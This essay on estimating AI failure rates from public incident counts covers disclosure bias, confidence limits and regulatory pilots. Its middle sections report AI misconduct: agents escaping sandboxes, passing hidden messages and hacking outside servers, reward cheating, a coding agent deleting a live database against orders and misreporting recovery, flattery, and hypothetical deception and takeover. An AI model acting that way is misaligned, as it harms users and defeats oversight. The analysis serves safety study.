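The filters do not explain all of these differences. The most important other cause is that a crash is visible, because it leaves damage, often happens in front of witnesses, and brings the police. Cars without permits would still have crashed in public, as Uber's did. A harmful conversation happens in private, and the person who knows most about it may be dead. Schwarcz and Wolff draw the same contrast between car crashes and chatbots that fail to alert anyone about a user who may be suicidal.

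Causation is also easier to establish for cars. Investigators can reconstruct a collision from sensor data, but a suicide usually has several causes, some of which began before the person used a chatbot. Driverless cars can be compared with human drivers, but nobody knows what would have happened to the same distressed users without a chatbot. Driverless cars also spread more slowly because Waymo has to buy and maintain each one, while a chatbot company can add a million users in a week.

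Car regulators already had the power to order recalls when driverless cars arrived. Chatbots had no such regulator, so even a more carefully reviewed chatbot might have failed without anyone being required to report it.

The comparison therefore cannot show how much of the cars' better disclosure record is due to permits and insurance. Cruise passed through the same filters as Waymo and still concealed the worst part of its crash. The comparison better supports the narrower conclusion that slow expansion limits how many people an early failure can reach, and that a duty to report lets others hear of it sooner.

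Chatbot failures were also less visible than they had to be. Bystanders don't see a harmful conversation, but the developer's systems process every word of it. OpenAI could estimate the share of users who showed signs of suicidal planning, but no rule required it to tell anyone what its systems detected. The Raine complaint alleges that those systems flagged hundreds of one boy's messages while he was still alive.

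## Correct incident counts for what was never deployed or disclosed

Waymo publishes its mileage, so anyone can calculate its crashes per mile. Most organisations that use AI publish neither its failures nor how often they use it. Outsiders usually have only a count of public incidents, which can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to safety.

For one kind of use, such as answering questions about returns, the count is the product of four numbers:

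public incidents = uses allowed × failure rate × chance of being noticed and traced to AI × disclosure rate

The disclosure rate here applies to failures that someone has noticed and traced to AI. If any of the four numbers is zero, the count is also zero, as it was for the housing-benefit agent's 400 wrongful refusals.

Each filter changes several of these numbers, sometimes in opposite directions.

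| Filter | Uses allowed | Failure rate | Noticed and traced | Disclosure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company caution | Fewer, with dangerous uses last | Lower if someone approves each output | Higher while someone checks the output | Lower if managers fear embarrassment |
| Liability | Fewer where injured people can sue | Lower for harms that are easy to trace | Lower if a vendor avoids keeping logs | Lower after a settlement, higher after a trial |
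| Insurance | Fewer if the insurer refuses and the customer knows it | Lower if the insurer requires safeguards | Higher if the insurer requires logs | Lower if the insurer keeps its findings private |
| Procurement | Fewer, sometimes for reasons other than safety | Lower if a trial exposes a fault | Higher if the buyer can inspect logs | Higher only if the contract requires reports |

Insurers' records suggest that many AI failures go uncounted because nobody traces them to AI. Hinton (2026), in *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says*, reports that AI is second in the insurer Allianz's annual ranking of business risks but outside the top 20 in claims data. Allianz attributes the gap to insurers recording many AI losses as cyber, product liability or directors' liability claims, and says most insurers cannot yet track AI's part in them. Michael Daum, who leads Allianz's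 centre for AI claims, calls the confirmed losses "almost certainly just the tip of the iceberg". He may be right, but businesses also worry about losses that have not happened yet, so the gap does not measure how many claims are mislabelled.

### What 1,000 uses without a failure can show

Suppose shops use a model one million times to answer customers, and it fails once in 10,000 uses, or 100 times in total. If people notice half of these failures and trace them to AI, and 40% of those become public, the record contains 20 incidents.

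Suppose hospitals have used the same model for only 1,000 doses, and it fails at the same rate. The expected number of failures is 0.1, so there have probably been none yet. The record then shows 20 refund errors and no wrong doses, although the model is equally unreliable at both tasks.

The hospitals' record could easily look the same even if the model were much worse at dosing. If each use independently fails with probability p, the chance that n uses all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ.

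| True failure rate | Chance of no failures in 1,000 uses |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% |
| 3 in 1,000 | 5% |

If the true rate were 3 in 1,000, a run of 1,000 good doses would happen only 5% of the time, and even less often at higher rates. Statisticians therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 3 in 1,000. This is an example of the rule of three, which puts the upper limit at about 3/n after n uses without a failure. The three comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

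This limit is thirty times the failure rate in the shops. If the hospitals processed 50,000 orders a year, it would allow up to 150 wrong doses. The same rule explains why the refund agent's insurer needed about 30,000 test conversations without an error.

The rule assumes that somebody would have seen any failure. After 1,000 uses with no public incident, an outsider who hears of only a fifth of failures, as in the shops, can set an upper limit on the failure rate no lower than 15 in 1,000. The rule also assumes that later uses resemble the earlier ones, so it can't be relied on if the model behaves well only when it detects that someone is watching.

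A reported count of zero needs the same care. Risk & Insurance's *Human Error, Not AI Agents, Is Driving Cyber Losses* (2026) reports that the cyber insurer Resilience attributed none of its losses in the first half of 2026 to AI-specific attacks, such as hidden instructions that hijack an agent. But 85.3% of its losses came from people who believed a fraudulent voice, message or request. Criminals may have used AI to clone some of those voices, and Resilience presumably didn't count those cases as AI-specific attacks. To set an upper limit on how often agents are hijacked, a reader would also need to know how many of Resilience's customers use them.

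### A falling count with no gain in safety

Suppose the shops triple their use of the chatbot over the next two years. The model does not improve, and people still notice and trace half of its failures, but disclosure falls from 40% to 10% because more customers accept a quiet settlement.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | 1 million | 3 million |
| Failures, at 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 300 |
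| Failures that people notice and trace to AI | 50 | 150 |
| Public incidents | 20 | 15 |
| Public incidents per million uses | 20 | 5 |

Although the chatbot now misleads three times as many customers, the shops could truthfully advertise that public incidents have fallen by 25% and incidents per use by 75%.

Conversely, if a new law raised disclosure back to 40%, the count would jump from 15 to 60, and the chatbot would wrongly seem to have become four times as dangerous.

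In September 2026, OpenAI introduced a system for reporting cases where its models act against their developers' intentions, and revealed six more incidents at the same time (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*). A month later it disclosed another four, including two that it rated critical but had not discovered or disclosed until months after they happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). Anyone who sorts these cases by disclosure date will see a surge in autumn 2026, partly because OpenAI had started to report them.

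### What the AI Incident Database collects

Many published incident counts, including those in Stanford's annual AI Index, come from the AI Incident Database, which Booth (2026), writing in TIME, calls "a crowd-sourced repository of media reports". The database covers harms and near misses. Members of the public and experts submit reports, editors search for more, and all reports about one event go under one incident number. On 21 September 2026, the newest incident on the database's home page was number 1697 and the newest report was number 7977. These are the highest numbers in use, so the totals may differ slightly.

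Globaia cites the AI Index as reporting fewer than 100 AI incidents a year until 2022 and 362 in 2025. Part of any such rise depends on where editors look. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that the database Atherton edits added 148 incidents from May to July 2026, up from 109 in the previous three months and 108 in the three months before that. But reports of faked videos around Kosovo's election had led Atherton to search the local press and work backwards through older cases, and at least 15 of the 148 incidents concern Kosovo. Atherton warns against reading such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs.

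Incidents also vary greatly in size. Two scams that used AI-generated pictures of missing dogs count as two incidents. Discord's moderation system reportedly banned more than 8,000 users by mistake, and that counts as one incident. Waymo's entries into closed freeway lanes also count as one, although its recall filing in June described more than a dozen.

The OECD monitor, which processes news articles automatically, listed about 18,100 incidents and hazards in October 2026, more than ten times as many as the AI Incident Database. Mills (2026) reported in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents in September. Many of those might not meet the AI Incident Database's definition, but the difference shows how little people can learn from a public total about what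 companies see internally.

The total also mixes uses that the formula would keep apart. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to classify the database's incidents, and tags 51% as intentional. A fraudster who fakes a celebrity's endorsement doesn't need approval from an insurer or a procurement office, so those cases don't show how approved uses perform. Only 2% of incidents happened before deployment, which fits the expectation that faults found in buyers' trials rarely become public. The tracker puts 35% in the EU's high-risk category, but calculating a failure rate would also require the number of high-risk uses.

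### The incident-to-usage index

Trout and colleagues tried to measure whether AI fails less often per use. They built one index of incidents and one of usage, both for 2023 to 2025. Each index averages several series, each scaled to equal 1 in its first year, so the indices show growth rather than absolute numbers.

| Series in the incident index | How it could mislead |
|---|---|
| Incidents involving generative or frontier AI in the AI Incident Database | Journalists may lose interest in routine failures |
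| OpenAI's content moderation and reports of child abuse material | Better detection produces more cases |
| Anthropic's banned accounts and reports of child abuse material | As for OpenAI, with some 2023 data missing |
| Lawsuits over generative or frontier AI, mostly American | A lawsuit is an allegation, and lawyers' interest changes |

The usage index combines monthly users of Google's Gemini, weekly users and daily messages for ChatGPT, the number of tokens (fragments of text or other data) that models process, and business spending on access to models. Business spending counts double because the other series mostly reflect consumers.

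Incidents grew by about 100% a year and usage by about 350%. By 2025, the incident index had reached 3.77 and the usage index 19.26, so the ratio of incidents to usage had fallen to 19.6% of its 2023 level. Trout and colleagues take this as a sign that AI has become more reliable and that people have learned where it works, but they caution that three yearly figures are too few, and the data too noisy, for a strong conclusion.

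#### The same decline without better AI

Suppose the failure rate stayed the same, so that failures grew 19-fold along with usage. Suppose also that the share of failures that people noticed and traced to AI fell from 50% to 25%, and the share of those that were disclosed fell from 40% to 16%. The public would have heard of 20% of failures in 2023 and 4% in 2025. Public incidents would have grown 3.85-fold, almost exactly as much as the index did.

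Trout and colleagues tested whether their result depended on any particular series. When they removed one series at a time, the 2025 ratio ranged from 11.2% to 30.9% of its starting level. They then removed every possible pair, and in all, the ratio fell clearly in 44 of 45 versions.

These tests protect well against one bad series, but not against a bias that several series share. In the exception, which left out both the AI Incident Database and the lawsuits and kept only the companies' own reports, the ratio rose sharply. Missing data for 2023 explains at least part of that rise, so the rise is not good evidence that AI got worse. But every version that showed a decline included the database, the lawsuits or both, and those are the two series that depend on outsiders learning about a failure.

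The database's contributors and editors can also process only so many incidents. To keep pace with the usage index, they would have had to process about 19 times as many in 2025 as in 2023. Editors also keep adding old cases, and Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) notes that figures for past years change as a result. At least 37 of the incidents added between May and July 2026 are dated 2025, so a count made in April would have missed them. These additions are far too few to explain a fivefold decline, but the delay in adding cases makes the latest year look better than it was.

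Usage is also hard to measure. A model that reasons at length before answering can use many times as many tokens on the same question, so incidents per token can fall even if the answers are no better.

Other biases could make the index understate the decline. The companies' reports include harms they prevented, and better detection adds cases. Business spending may also understate growth in usage, because the price of a given level of performance has fallen.

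In one comparison, which uses only OpenAI's data, moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold from 2024 to 2025 while daily messages to ChatGPT grew 5.8-fold. The ratio of actions and reports to messages therefore fell by only about an eighth, whereas the combined index fell by more than half in an average year. Trout and colleagues suggest that OpenAI got better at finding violations. That is plausible, but the result would look the same if the rate of violations had barely changed. Either way, these figures mostly concern what users tried to do, so they are little help in judging whether a refund agent or a dosing tool makes fewer mistakes.

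AI probably did become more reliable. Scores on published tests of accuracy and alignment improved over successive generations of models, and those results do not depend on anyone disclosing a failure in use. A fivefold fall in noticing and disclosure would also be a large change for two years. But a combination of better reliability and less noticing and disclosure would fit the index just as well. If failures per use halved and the share that reached the public fell by 60%, the ratio would again end at 20% of its starting value, so the index cannot be used to tell a twofold improvement from a fivefold one.

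### Kenneally's 357 incidents

According to Hinton, Kenneally's study of cyber controls examined 357 public incidents from roughly April 2025 to March 2026, drawn from sources such as the AI Incident Database. For each one, she recorded the type of risk and its severity, and judged whether a standard cybersecurity control would plausibly have stopped the harm or greatly reduced it.

She found no standard control that applied in 329 cases (92%), and existing controls would have helped only in part in the other 28. For example, two-factor authentication and software updates wouldn't stop a lawyer from filing an invented citation, because nobody has broken into the lawyer's computer.

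A sample like this can show that certain failures happen and that a particular safeguard does not address them, even if it contains only a few dozen well-documented cases.

But the 92% is a share of public incidents, which exclude any that a control prevented. Suppose login checks and software updates had prevented another 500 incidents over the same year. The controls would then have helped in 528 of 857 cases, or 62%, while the public sample would still show 8%.

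Severity is also hard to estimate from such a sample. Kenneally found that harmful outputs made up a small share of incidents but a disproportionately large share of the most severe ones. News coverage may explain part of this. If a chatbot gives 10,000 harmful answers, of which ten contribute to a death, journalists might report all ten deaths and only ten of the other answers. Half of the public cases would then involve a death, compared with one in 1,000 of all cases. An insurer that set its price from the public cases would greatly overestimate the chance that a harmful answer contributes to a death.

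### Working back from a count

The formula can also be reversed to estimate the number of failures. The estimate is the number of public incidents divided by the chance that someone notices a failure and traces it to AI, and then by the disclosure rate. For the chatbot with 15 public incidents in 3 million uses, that gives 15 / (0.5 × 0.1) = 300 failures.

An outsider would rarely know either number so precisely. Suppose the best available estimates are that 25% to 75% of failures are noticed and traced, and that 5% to 20% of those are disclosed. The 15 incidents could then represent 100 to 1,200 failures, or between one in 30,000 uses and one in 2,500. The chatbot's failure rate could be anywhere from a third of the original rate of one in 10,000 to four times that rate.

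Deployers can narrow this range more easily than outsiders can. A hospital could add 60 deliberate errors to simulated orders and count how many the pharmacists catch. If they catch 30, staff probably notice about half of errors, although people who know about the exercise may check more carefully than usual. The hospital could then compare its confidential log with what it has made public to find its disclosure rate.

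An audit of randomly chosen decisions requires neither estimate. Comparing 500 of the housing-benefit agent's decisions with the applicants' pay slips would have revealed about ten wrongful refusals while the public count was zero.

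## Judge whether a small failure warns of a large one

Suppose the shop's chatbot invents a refund rule, and the hospital's committee learns that its dosing tool runs on the same model. To decide whether the refund error should worry it, the committee can ask three questions:

1. Would the same cause produce a failure in dosing?
2. Is there time to act before it does?
3. Would the people who can act treat the error as a warning, or as a bug to patch?

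The refund error is evidence about dosing only if errors in both would have the same cause. Even then, a patient may get the wrong dose if the vendor has no time to act or corrects only the refund answer.

### Whether the two uses share a cause

The vendor can test this by repeating the customer's question without the shop's instructions and documents. If the error disappears, the cause was probably local, such as an outdated returns page. If the model still invents a rule, the vendor can give it simulated drug orders that leave out a detail such as the patient's weight, and see whether it invents that too.

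Failures in different deployments are likely to share causes, because three developers supply most business deployments. In a 2020 essay, *Homogeneity vs heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios*, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger argued more broadly that most organisations will use an existing advanced model, because training one costs far more than running it. A competitor that trains its own will probably copy a method that worked, because a failed training run is expensive. Developers will also use each generation of models to help build the next. Hubinger therefore expects advanced systems to be about equally aligned, that is, to pursue their developers' intentions to about the same degree.

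One commenter replied that developers fine-tune models on different data for different tasks, and that alignment may depend heavily on this step. Hubinger answered that fine-tuning a sufficiently general model mostly directs it to a task without changing its goals. Another commenter compared AI systems to fighter planes, which look much alike in any given war because air forces soon retire inferior designs. But vehicles in general vary widely, so the conclusion depends on whether one compares AI with fighter planes or with all vehicles.

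After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI measured how often a model would attack the systems around it during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT's customers get. Two uses of one model can therefore share a fault that appears far more often in one than in the other.

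#### Similar systems that deceive

Hubinger argues that if similar systems all hid the same bad goals, they could wait and act together, leaving no early failure to learn from. A commenter compared this to a mutiny, in which the crew keeps quiet until it is strong enough to win.

The commenter who had raised fine-tuning objected that people often deceive each other for small gains and get caught, so AI systems probably will too. That commenter estimated the chance of several kinds of warning, assuming that abilities grow without a sudden jump and that nobody has solved the problem by the time systems can do such damage:

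- 95% for deception that causes minor damage
- 90% for something comparable to a crime, such as embezzlement
- 60% for major deliberate harm
- 20% for a failed attempt to take over the world

These are one person's guesses, but they narrow the disagreement. The mutiny argument is a strong reason not to expect a failed takeover, but a much weaker reason not to expect embezzlement, because a system can gain from stealing money without defeating everyone.

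### Four ways a good record can mislead

Holden Karnofsky, who writes the blog Cold Takes, wishes AI safety were more like car safety. A steering fault will probably show up on quiet streets before anyone drives the car in heavy traffic. In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, he gives four reasons why an AI system's good behaviour in easy conditions may not carry over to harder ones.

| Karnofsky's name for it | Why the record may mislead | His comparison |
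|---|---|---|
| The Lance Armstrong problem | The system may have become better at hiding bad behaviour | A cyclist who seemed clean for years while doping |
| The King Lear problem | The system may behave well only while people have power over it | Daughters who flattered their father until he gave up his throne |
| The lab mice problem | Today's systems may be too weak to show the behaviour that matters | Medicine that researchers have tried only on mice |
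| The first contact problem | Future systems may be so far beyond human abilities that no experience applies | Meeting extraterrestrials |

Volkswagen's diesel cars behaved differently when they were being tested. The company programmed them to limit emissions during laboratory tests, and on the road they emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide. Karnofsky guesses that regulators caught this by testing cars on the road and by working out what the software did. Neither method is easy to use on an AI system that would misbehave only if it could overpower people, because nobody can safely give it a real opportunity and researchers can read only parts of what happens inside a model.

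His later story on Cold Takes, *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, starts with customer-service systems that give false information about products. Companies train the systems until these errors become rare, and later do the same with theft and faked data. A manager then points to a chart showing a falling ratio of incidents to usage as proof of safety. But the ratio could have fallen because the systems became more honest, better at deception, or honest only when someone might catch them.

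The story is fiction, and ordinary refund errors don't involve a plan to deceive anyone, but part of the mechanism is real. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI found training had sometimes rewarded agents for cheating. In one case, an agent copied the program it was supposed to recreate and was rewarded for completing the task.

### What a clean record is worth

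A clean record is evidence for one explanation over another only if it is more likely under the first. Suppose the committee considers three kinds of system and starts with these probabilities:

| Kind of system | Probability before | Chance of a clean record in shops | Probability after a clean record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound everywhere | 40% | 90% | 72% |
| Unreliable everywhere | 50% | 10% | 10% |
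| Fails only at high stakes | 10% | 90% | 18% |

To get the last column, the committee multiplies the two numbers in each row, then divides the result by the sum of the products from all rows, which is 50%. For the sound system, that is 0.4 × 0.9 / 0.5 = 72%.

The clean record is strong evidence against general unreliability, because a sound system is nine times as likely to produce it as an unreliable one. But it doesn't help distinguish a sound system from one that fails only at high stakes. The sound system was four times as likely as the dangerous exception before the record, and it still is. The probability of the dangerous exception has risen from 10% to 18%, because the record has made general unreliability much less likely. More good years in shops would push that figure towards 20%.

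The committee needs a test that a sound system would be more likely to pass than one that fails only at high stakes. Suppose it runs simulated drug orders that the tool cannot distinguish from real ones, and a sound system would pass 90% of the time and the other 30%. If the tool passed, it would be 12 times as likely to be sound as to be the kind that fails only at high stakes, up from four times before the test.

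The committee would have learned more from a failure in the shops. If the cause was not local, such a failure would have raised the probability of general unreliability from 50% to 90%.

### Whether there is time to act

The hospital has time because it has not switched the tool on, but others may not have that time. In Karnofsky's story, developers replace an AI system with a much stronger one before anyone has diagnosed the first one's failure.

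The time people get also depends on how common the warnings are, as Weil concedes about punitive damages. Suppose one fault causes ten small failures for every catastrophe, in random order. The chance that the catastrophe comes first is then 1 in 11, or 9%. If the public hears of only one small failure in eight, as in the example at the start, there are only 1.25 public warnings per catastrophe, and the chance that the public gets no warning before the catastrophe rises to 1 / 2.25, or 44%.

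The developer that sees all ten failures still faces the 9% chance. Quiet settlements and confidential logs matter most when small failures are rare. With 1,000 small failures per catastrophe, the same secrecy would raise the public's risk only from 0.1% to 0.8%.

### Whether people see a warning or a bug

A patch is the right response if the cause is local. It can be harmful if it removes only the visible symptom, because people then stop looking for the cause.

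An event is more likely to change policy if it is sudden, affects ordinary people and surprises those who were not already worried. Those people also have to trace it to AI and respond with more caution, and someone needs to have a workable policy ready. In 2015, a cyberattack cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, but it made little lasting impression outside the security community. The 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline did not reach the pipeline's controls, but Americans queued for petrol and the White House got involved.

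Even a terrible event can fail some of these conditions. If someone used AI to start a pandemic, investigators might never establish that AI had helped, and governments might respond by speeding up medical AI. After a large cyberattack, companies might buy more AI to defend themselves. Near misses are even easier to dismiss. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* points out that some people take the close calls of the Cold War as proof that nuclear war was never likely.

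One remedy is to decide beforehand what would count as a warning. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* lists seven behaviours to watch for, including deception, efforts to avoid shutdown and unauthorised acquisition of resources. It grades the evidence from 0 to 5. Level 1 covers behaviour seen only in research or controlled tests, while level 4 includes widespread incidents in real use and measurable harm. The scale needs a further rule for cases like the Hugging Face attack, which began in a controlled test but harmed an outside company.

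### Four failures from Sydney to Hugging Face

#### Bing's Sydney, 2023

In February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4 to its Bing search engine. In a two-hour conversation, the chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. It threatened other users. The failure showed that a chatbot could seem normal in short exchanges and become erratic in long ones.

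Microsoft limited conversations to five turns, then gradually relaxed the limit. The limit prevented the long conversations in which the failure occurred, but may not have fixed its cause. Microsoft had time to act earlier, since a user had complained about the chatbot's behaviour on a Microsoft forum in November 2022.

Sydney's outbursts became much rarer, but when Adam Raine's parents sued, OpenAI admitted that long conversations could still weaken ChatGPT's safeguards. The two chatbots used different models and failed in different ways, so this does not prove that the failures shared a cause. But a developer that had treated Sydney as a warning would have tested conversations hundreds of messages long.

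#### The GPT-4o rollback, 2025

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model sycophantic, or prone to flattery. OpenAI traced this partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Some testers had felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the measurements looked good.

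After withdrawing the update, OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy before future releases. But sycophancy was still a problem in August 2025, as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares note in *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

This is the clearest of the four cases for a shared cause behind small and large failures, because people used the same chatbot for essays and for conversations about suicide. The small failure and the large ones happened at almost the same time. Adam Raine died about two weeks before the update, but the public did not learn of his case until August, after the comic failure had already been in the news.

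#### Replit's deleted database, 2025

In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent from the software company Replit. The agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives, although he had told it to make no changes. It then told him, wrongly, that he could not restore the data.

The failure showed that a written instruction does not reliably restrain an agent that has the access to do what the instruction forbids. The same would apply to a dosing tool that can enter orders. Replit apologised, automatically separated test databases from live ones, and added a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. Both changes are good repairs because they limit the damage even if the agent still disobeys.

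But they protected only Replit's customers. That same month, Google's coding agent Gemini CLI destroyed a user's files after misjudging whether a command had worked. Later in the year, another Google coding tool, Antigravity, wiped a user's drive. Other companies had not needed to treat Replit's failure as a warning about their own products.

#### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, 2026

The best-documented case began in May 2026, when agents that OpenAI was training and meant to keep isolated found ways to reach the internet and leave messages for one another. An OpenAI team noticed in late May. Axios reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June and that the staff on call decided not to stop the test.

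In early July, the agents' activity brought down an internal service. Security staff repaired and rebuilt it, then resumed testing. By 8 July the agents had restored their message board and regained internet access, and three days later they were running code on Hugging Face's servers.

The small failure in May and the large one in July had the same cause, and OpenAI had more than six weeks to act but did not recognise the warning. OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the outage did not know about the message board or understand its significance. They repaired a security fault, but the agents still tended to look for others. An anonymous employee told Booth (*How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, 2026) that similar escapes had happened before and "we always try to patch them".

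The investigation also identified a cause that could matter outside cybersecurity. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. Agents with no acceptable way to finish often tried increasingly risky methods instead of giving up. A benefits agent with missing documents, or a dosing tool with an incomplete order, would face a milder version of the same situation.

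OpenAI changed much more after this failure than after the first patch. It paused some training, delayed its Astra model and extended monitoring to its internal tests. For the most severe alerts, staff now have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI has since released Astra.

It is unclear whether these measures worked. Collins (2026), in *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks*, reported another incident in September, and OpenAI disclosed more in October. But some of those OpenAI disclosed had happened months earlier, so those older incidents don't show that the new measures failed. Anthropic and Meta also said that their models had hacked real systems during tests, which supports Hubinger's expectation that competing developers will build systems with similar faults.

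### Whether clear warnings will come

After the attack, Soares told reporters that people should take it "as a warning shot to not make them smarter" (Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control*). He and Yudkowsky had already argued that such warnings would probably fail. In their view, a superintelligent system would not make a clumsy mistake that let people stop it, so any disaster that people survive would probably come from a weaker system, and they could draw the wrong lesson from it. For example, if someone tricked a model into helping with a weapon, a developer might conclude that it needed a smarter model that was harder to trick.

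Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that developers can learn enough from failures. After the Apollo 1 fire killed three astronauts, NASA's engineers could trace the probable causes to particular wires and materials, and six of the seven later Moon landing attempts succeeded. But Yudkowsky and Soares write that when an AI system misbehaves, its developer retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare. Society may not learn enough from failures either. They note that risky virus research continued largely unchecked after COVID-19, even though experts had not ruled out a laboratory leak.

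*Preparing for a warning shot*, an essay on the EA Forum, gives reasons to expect more warnings than this. AI systems are very good at some tasks and poor at others, so one might attempt something dangerous and fail because it misjudged its abilities. Developers also replace models often, so a system that expects retraining to change its goals might make a clumsy attempt now instead of waiting. The essay does not claim that such warnings are likely or sufficient, and it notes that people could respond badly.

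The events of 2026 support the essay's view on whether partial failures will be visible. The agents got into dozens of servers, but they got in each other's way, and some wasted days on a stricter scoring rule than the one OpenAI was using. Others refused to take part. OpenAI called the incident a warning shot, which is hard to reconcile with the "collective shrug" that Yudkowsky and Soares saw in response to earlier signs. OpenAI's investigation got closer to the causes than Yudkowsky and Soares would have expected, although the company says only that rewards for cheating may have contributed.

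Their argument that people can draw the wrong lesson from a small failure is harder to dismiss. OpenAI concluded that it needed better monitoring, training and isolation, while Soares concluded that developers should stop making models smarter. The facts are consistent with both conclusions. The warning in early July also came partly because the agents overloaded the service they were using. More capable agents might have avoided overloading it, and then nobody would have opened an investigation that week.

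## Choose rules that bring failures out earlier

Governments, insurers and buyers can make discoveries like OpenAI's in July depend less on luck, and five kinds of rule could help.

| Rule | Failures it could bring out | Who would hear first |
|---|---|---|
| Staged permission | Common errors in the first few hundred cases | Supervising doctors and the state |
| Protected near-miss reports | Errors that staff catch in time | A neutral agency |
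| Pooled claims | Patterns too thin for one insurer to see | Researchers who read the files |
| Conditions on payment and purchase | Causes of large losses, and faults that other customers found | Insurers and buyers |
| Compulsory catastrophe insurance | Dangerous behaviour inside a few developers | Their shared insurer |

### Staged permission in Utah

In October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI system prescribes acne treatments. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* describes how patients upload photos of their face and the system recommends a treatment. The system can prescribe only creams and other topical drugs, and clinicians handle everything else.

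Supervision loosens as the number of patients grows. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. But Zaid Fadul, Nolla's chief medical adviser, told KSL that the second stage would cover about 500 more patients, ending at roughly the 600th.

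If 100 patients were treated without a failure, the rule of three would rule out failure rates above about 3%. With 500 patients, it would rule out rates above about 0.6%. A rate of 0.6% would mean 300 failures if Nolla went on to treat 50,000 people. A fault that affects one patient in 1,000 has a 61% chance of not appearing among the first 500. Staged permission can therefore expose a system that is often wrong, but it probably won't expose one that causes serious harm only rarely. Fadul said Nolla had also tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. If the system made no errors in those cases, the limit would fall to about 0.03%, but he did not say how many it got wrong.

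Another Utah pilot, in which the company Legion renews psychiatric prescriptions, has explicit pass marks. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* reports that clinicians must agree with the system in more than 98% of the first 250 cases, which they review in advance, and 99% of the next 1,000, which they review afterwards. A system that passed with nine disagreements in 1,000 could still have a true disagreement rate of about 1.6%. The clinician and the system can also make the same mistake, so agreement doesn't guarantee safety.

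The best evidence so far comes from Doctronic's pilot of a system that renews existing prescriptions. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* gives an update from about three months in. A licensed practitioner still had to authorise every request, and nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the state, but outside testers had found weaknesses that a hostile user might exploit. The office said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

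Staged permission takes up doctors' time and makes patients wait for wider access. Its main weakness is that supervision falls as the number of people at risk rises. Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) warns that human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". In the Doctronic pilot, physicians review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug and then about 10% of later ones, chosen at random, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. If a later fault harmed five patients, a 10% sample would have a 41% chance of including at least one of them.

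Starting the count again for each class of drug is a good rule, and the state should apply it to major model updates too. Otherwise a company could earn lighter oversight with one model and then switch to another. Companies also have reason to use a good record to justify uses it doesn't cover. Fadul hopes to extend AI prescribing to patients as young as 13 and sees promise in treating urinary infections and flu, but 500 good acne prescriptions are little evidence of how well an AI would treat either illness.

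Doctors have also objected to how the state approved the Doctronic pilot. Eleven of the 14 members of the medical board signed a letter about it in April, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that the state had not consulted it, and argued that every refill needs a fresh clinical judgment. The head of the state's AI office told KSL that board members did help develop the Nolla pilot.

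### Near-miss reports from pilots

In 1974, a United Airlines crew misunderstood an instruction on the approach to Washington and narrowly missed a mountain in Virginia. United warned its own pilots. About six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the next year, but pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which cannot punish them, has collected the reports since 1976. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System receives roughly 100,000 a year from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others. Analysts can phone the person who filed a report for details before they remove the names, and NASA publishes warnings and a searchable database.

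If a pilot breaks a rule by mistake and reports it within ten days, the FAA will not fine her or suspend her licence, even if it learns of the violation from someone else. She loses this protection if she broke the rule deliberately, if the event was a crime or an accident, or if the FAA has found her in violation within the past five years. The protection does not stop injured passengers from suing.

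The volume of reports is good evidence that such protection encourages people to file them, but weaker evidence that the reports save lives, because aircraft, training and air traffic control also improved over the same decades. The reports also can't provide an error rate, because filing is voluntary.

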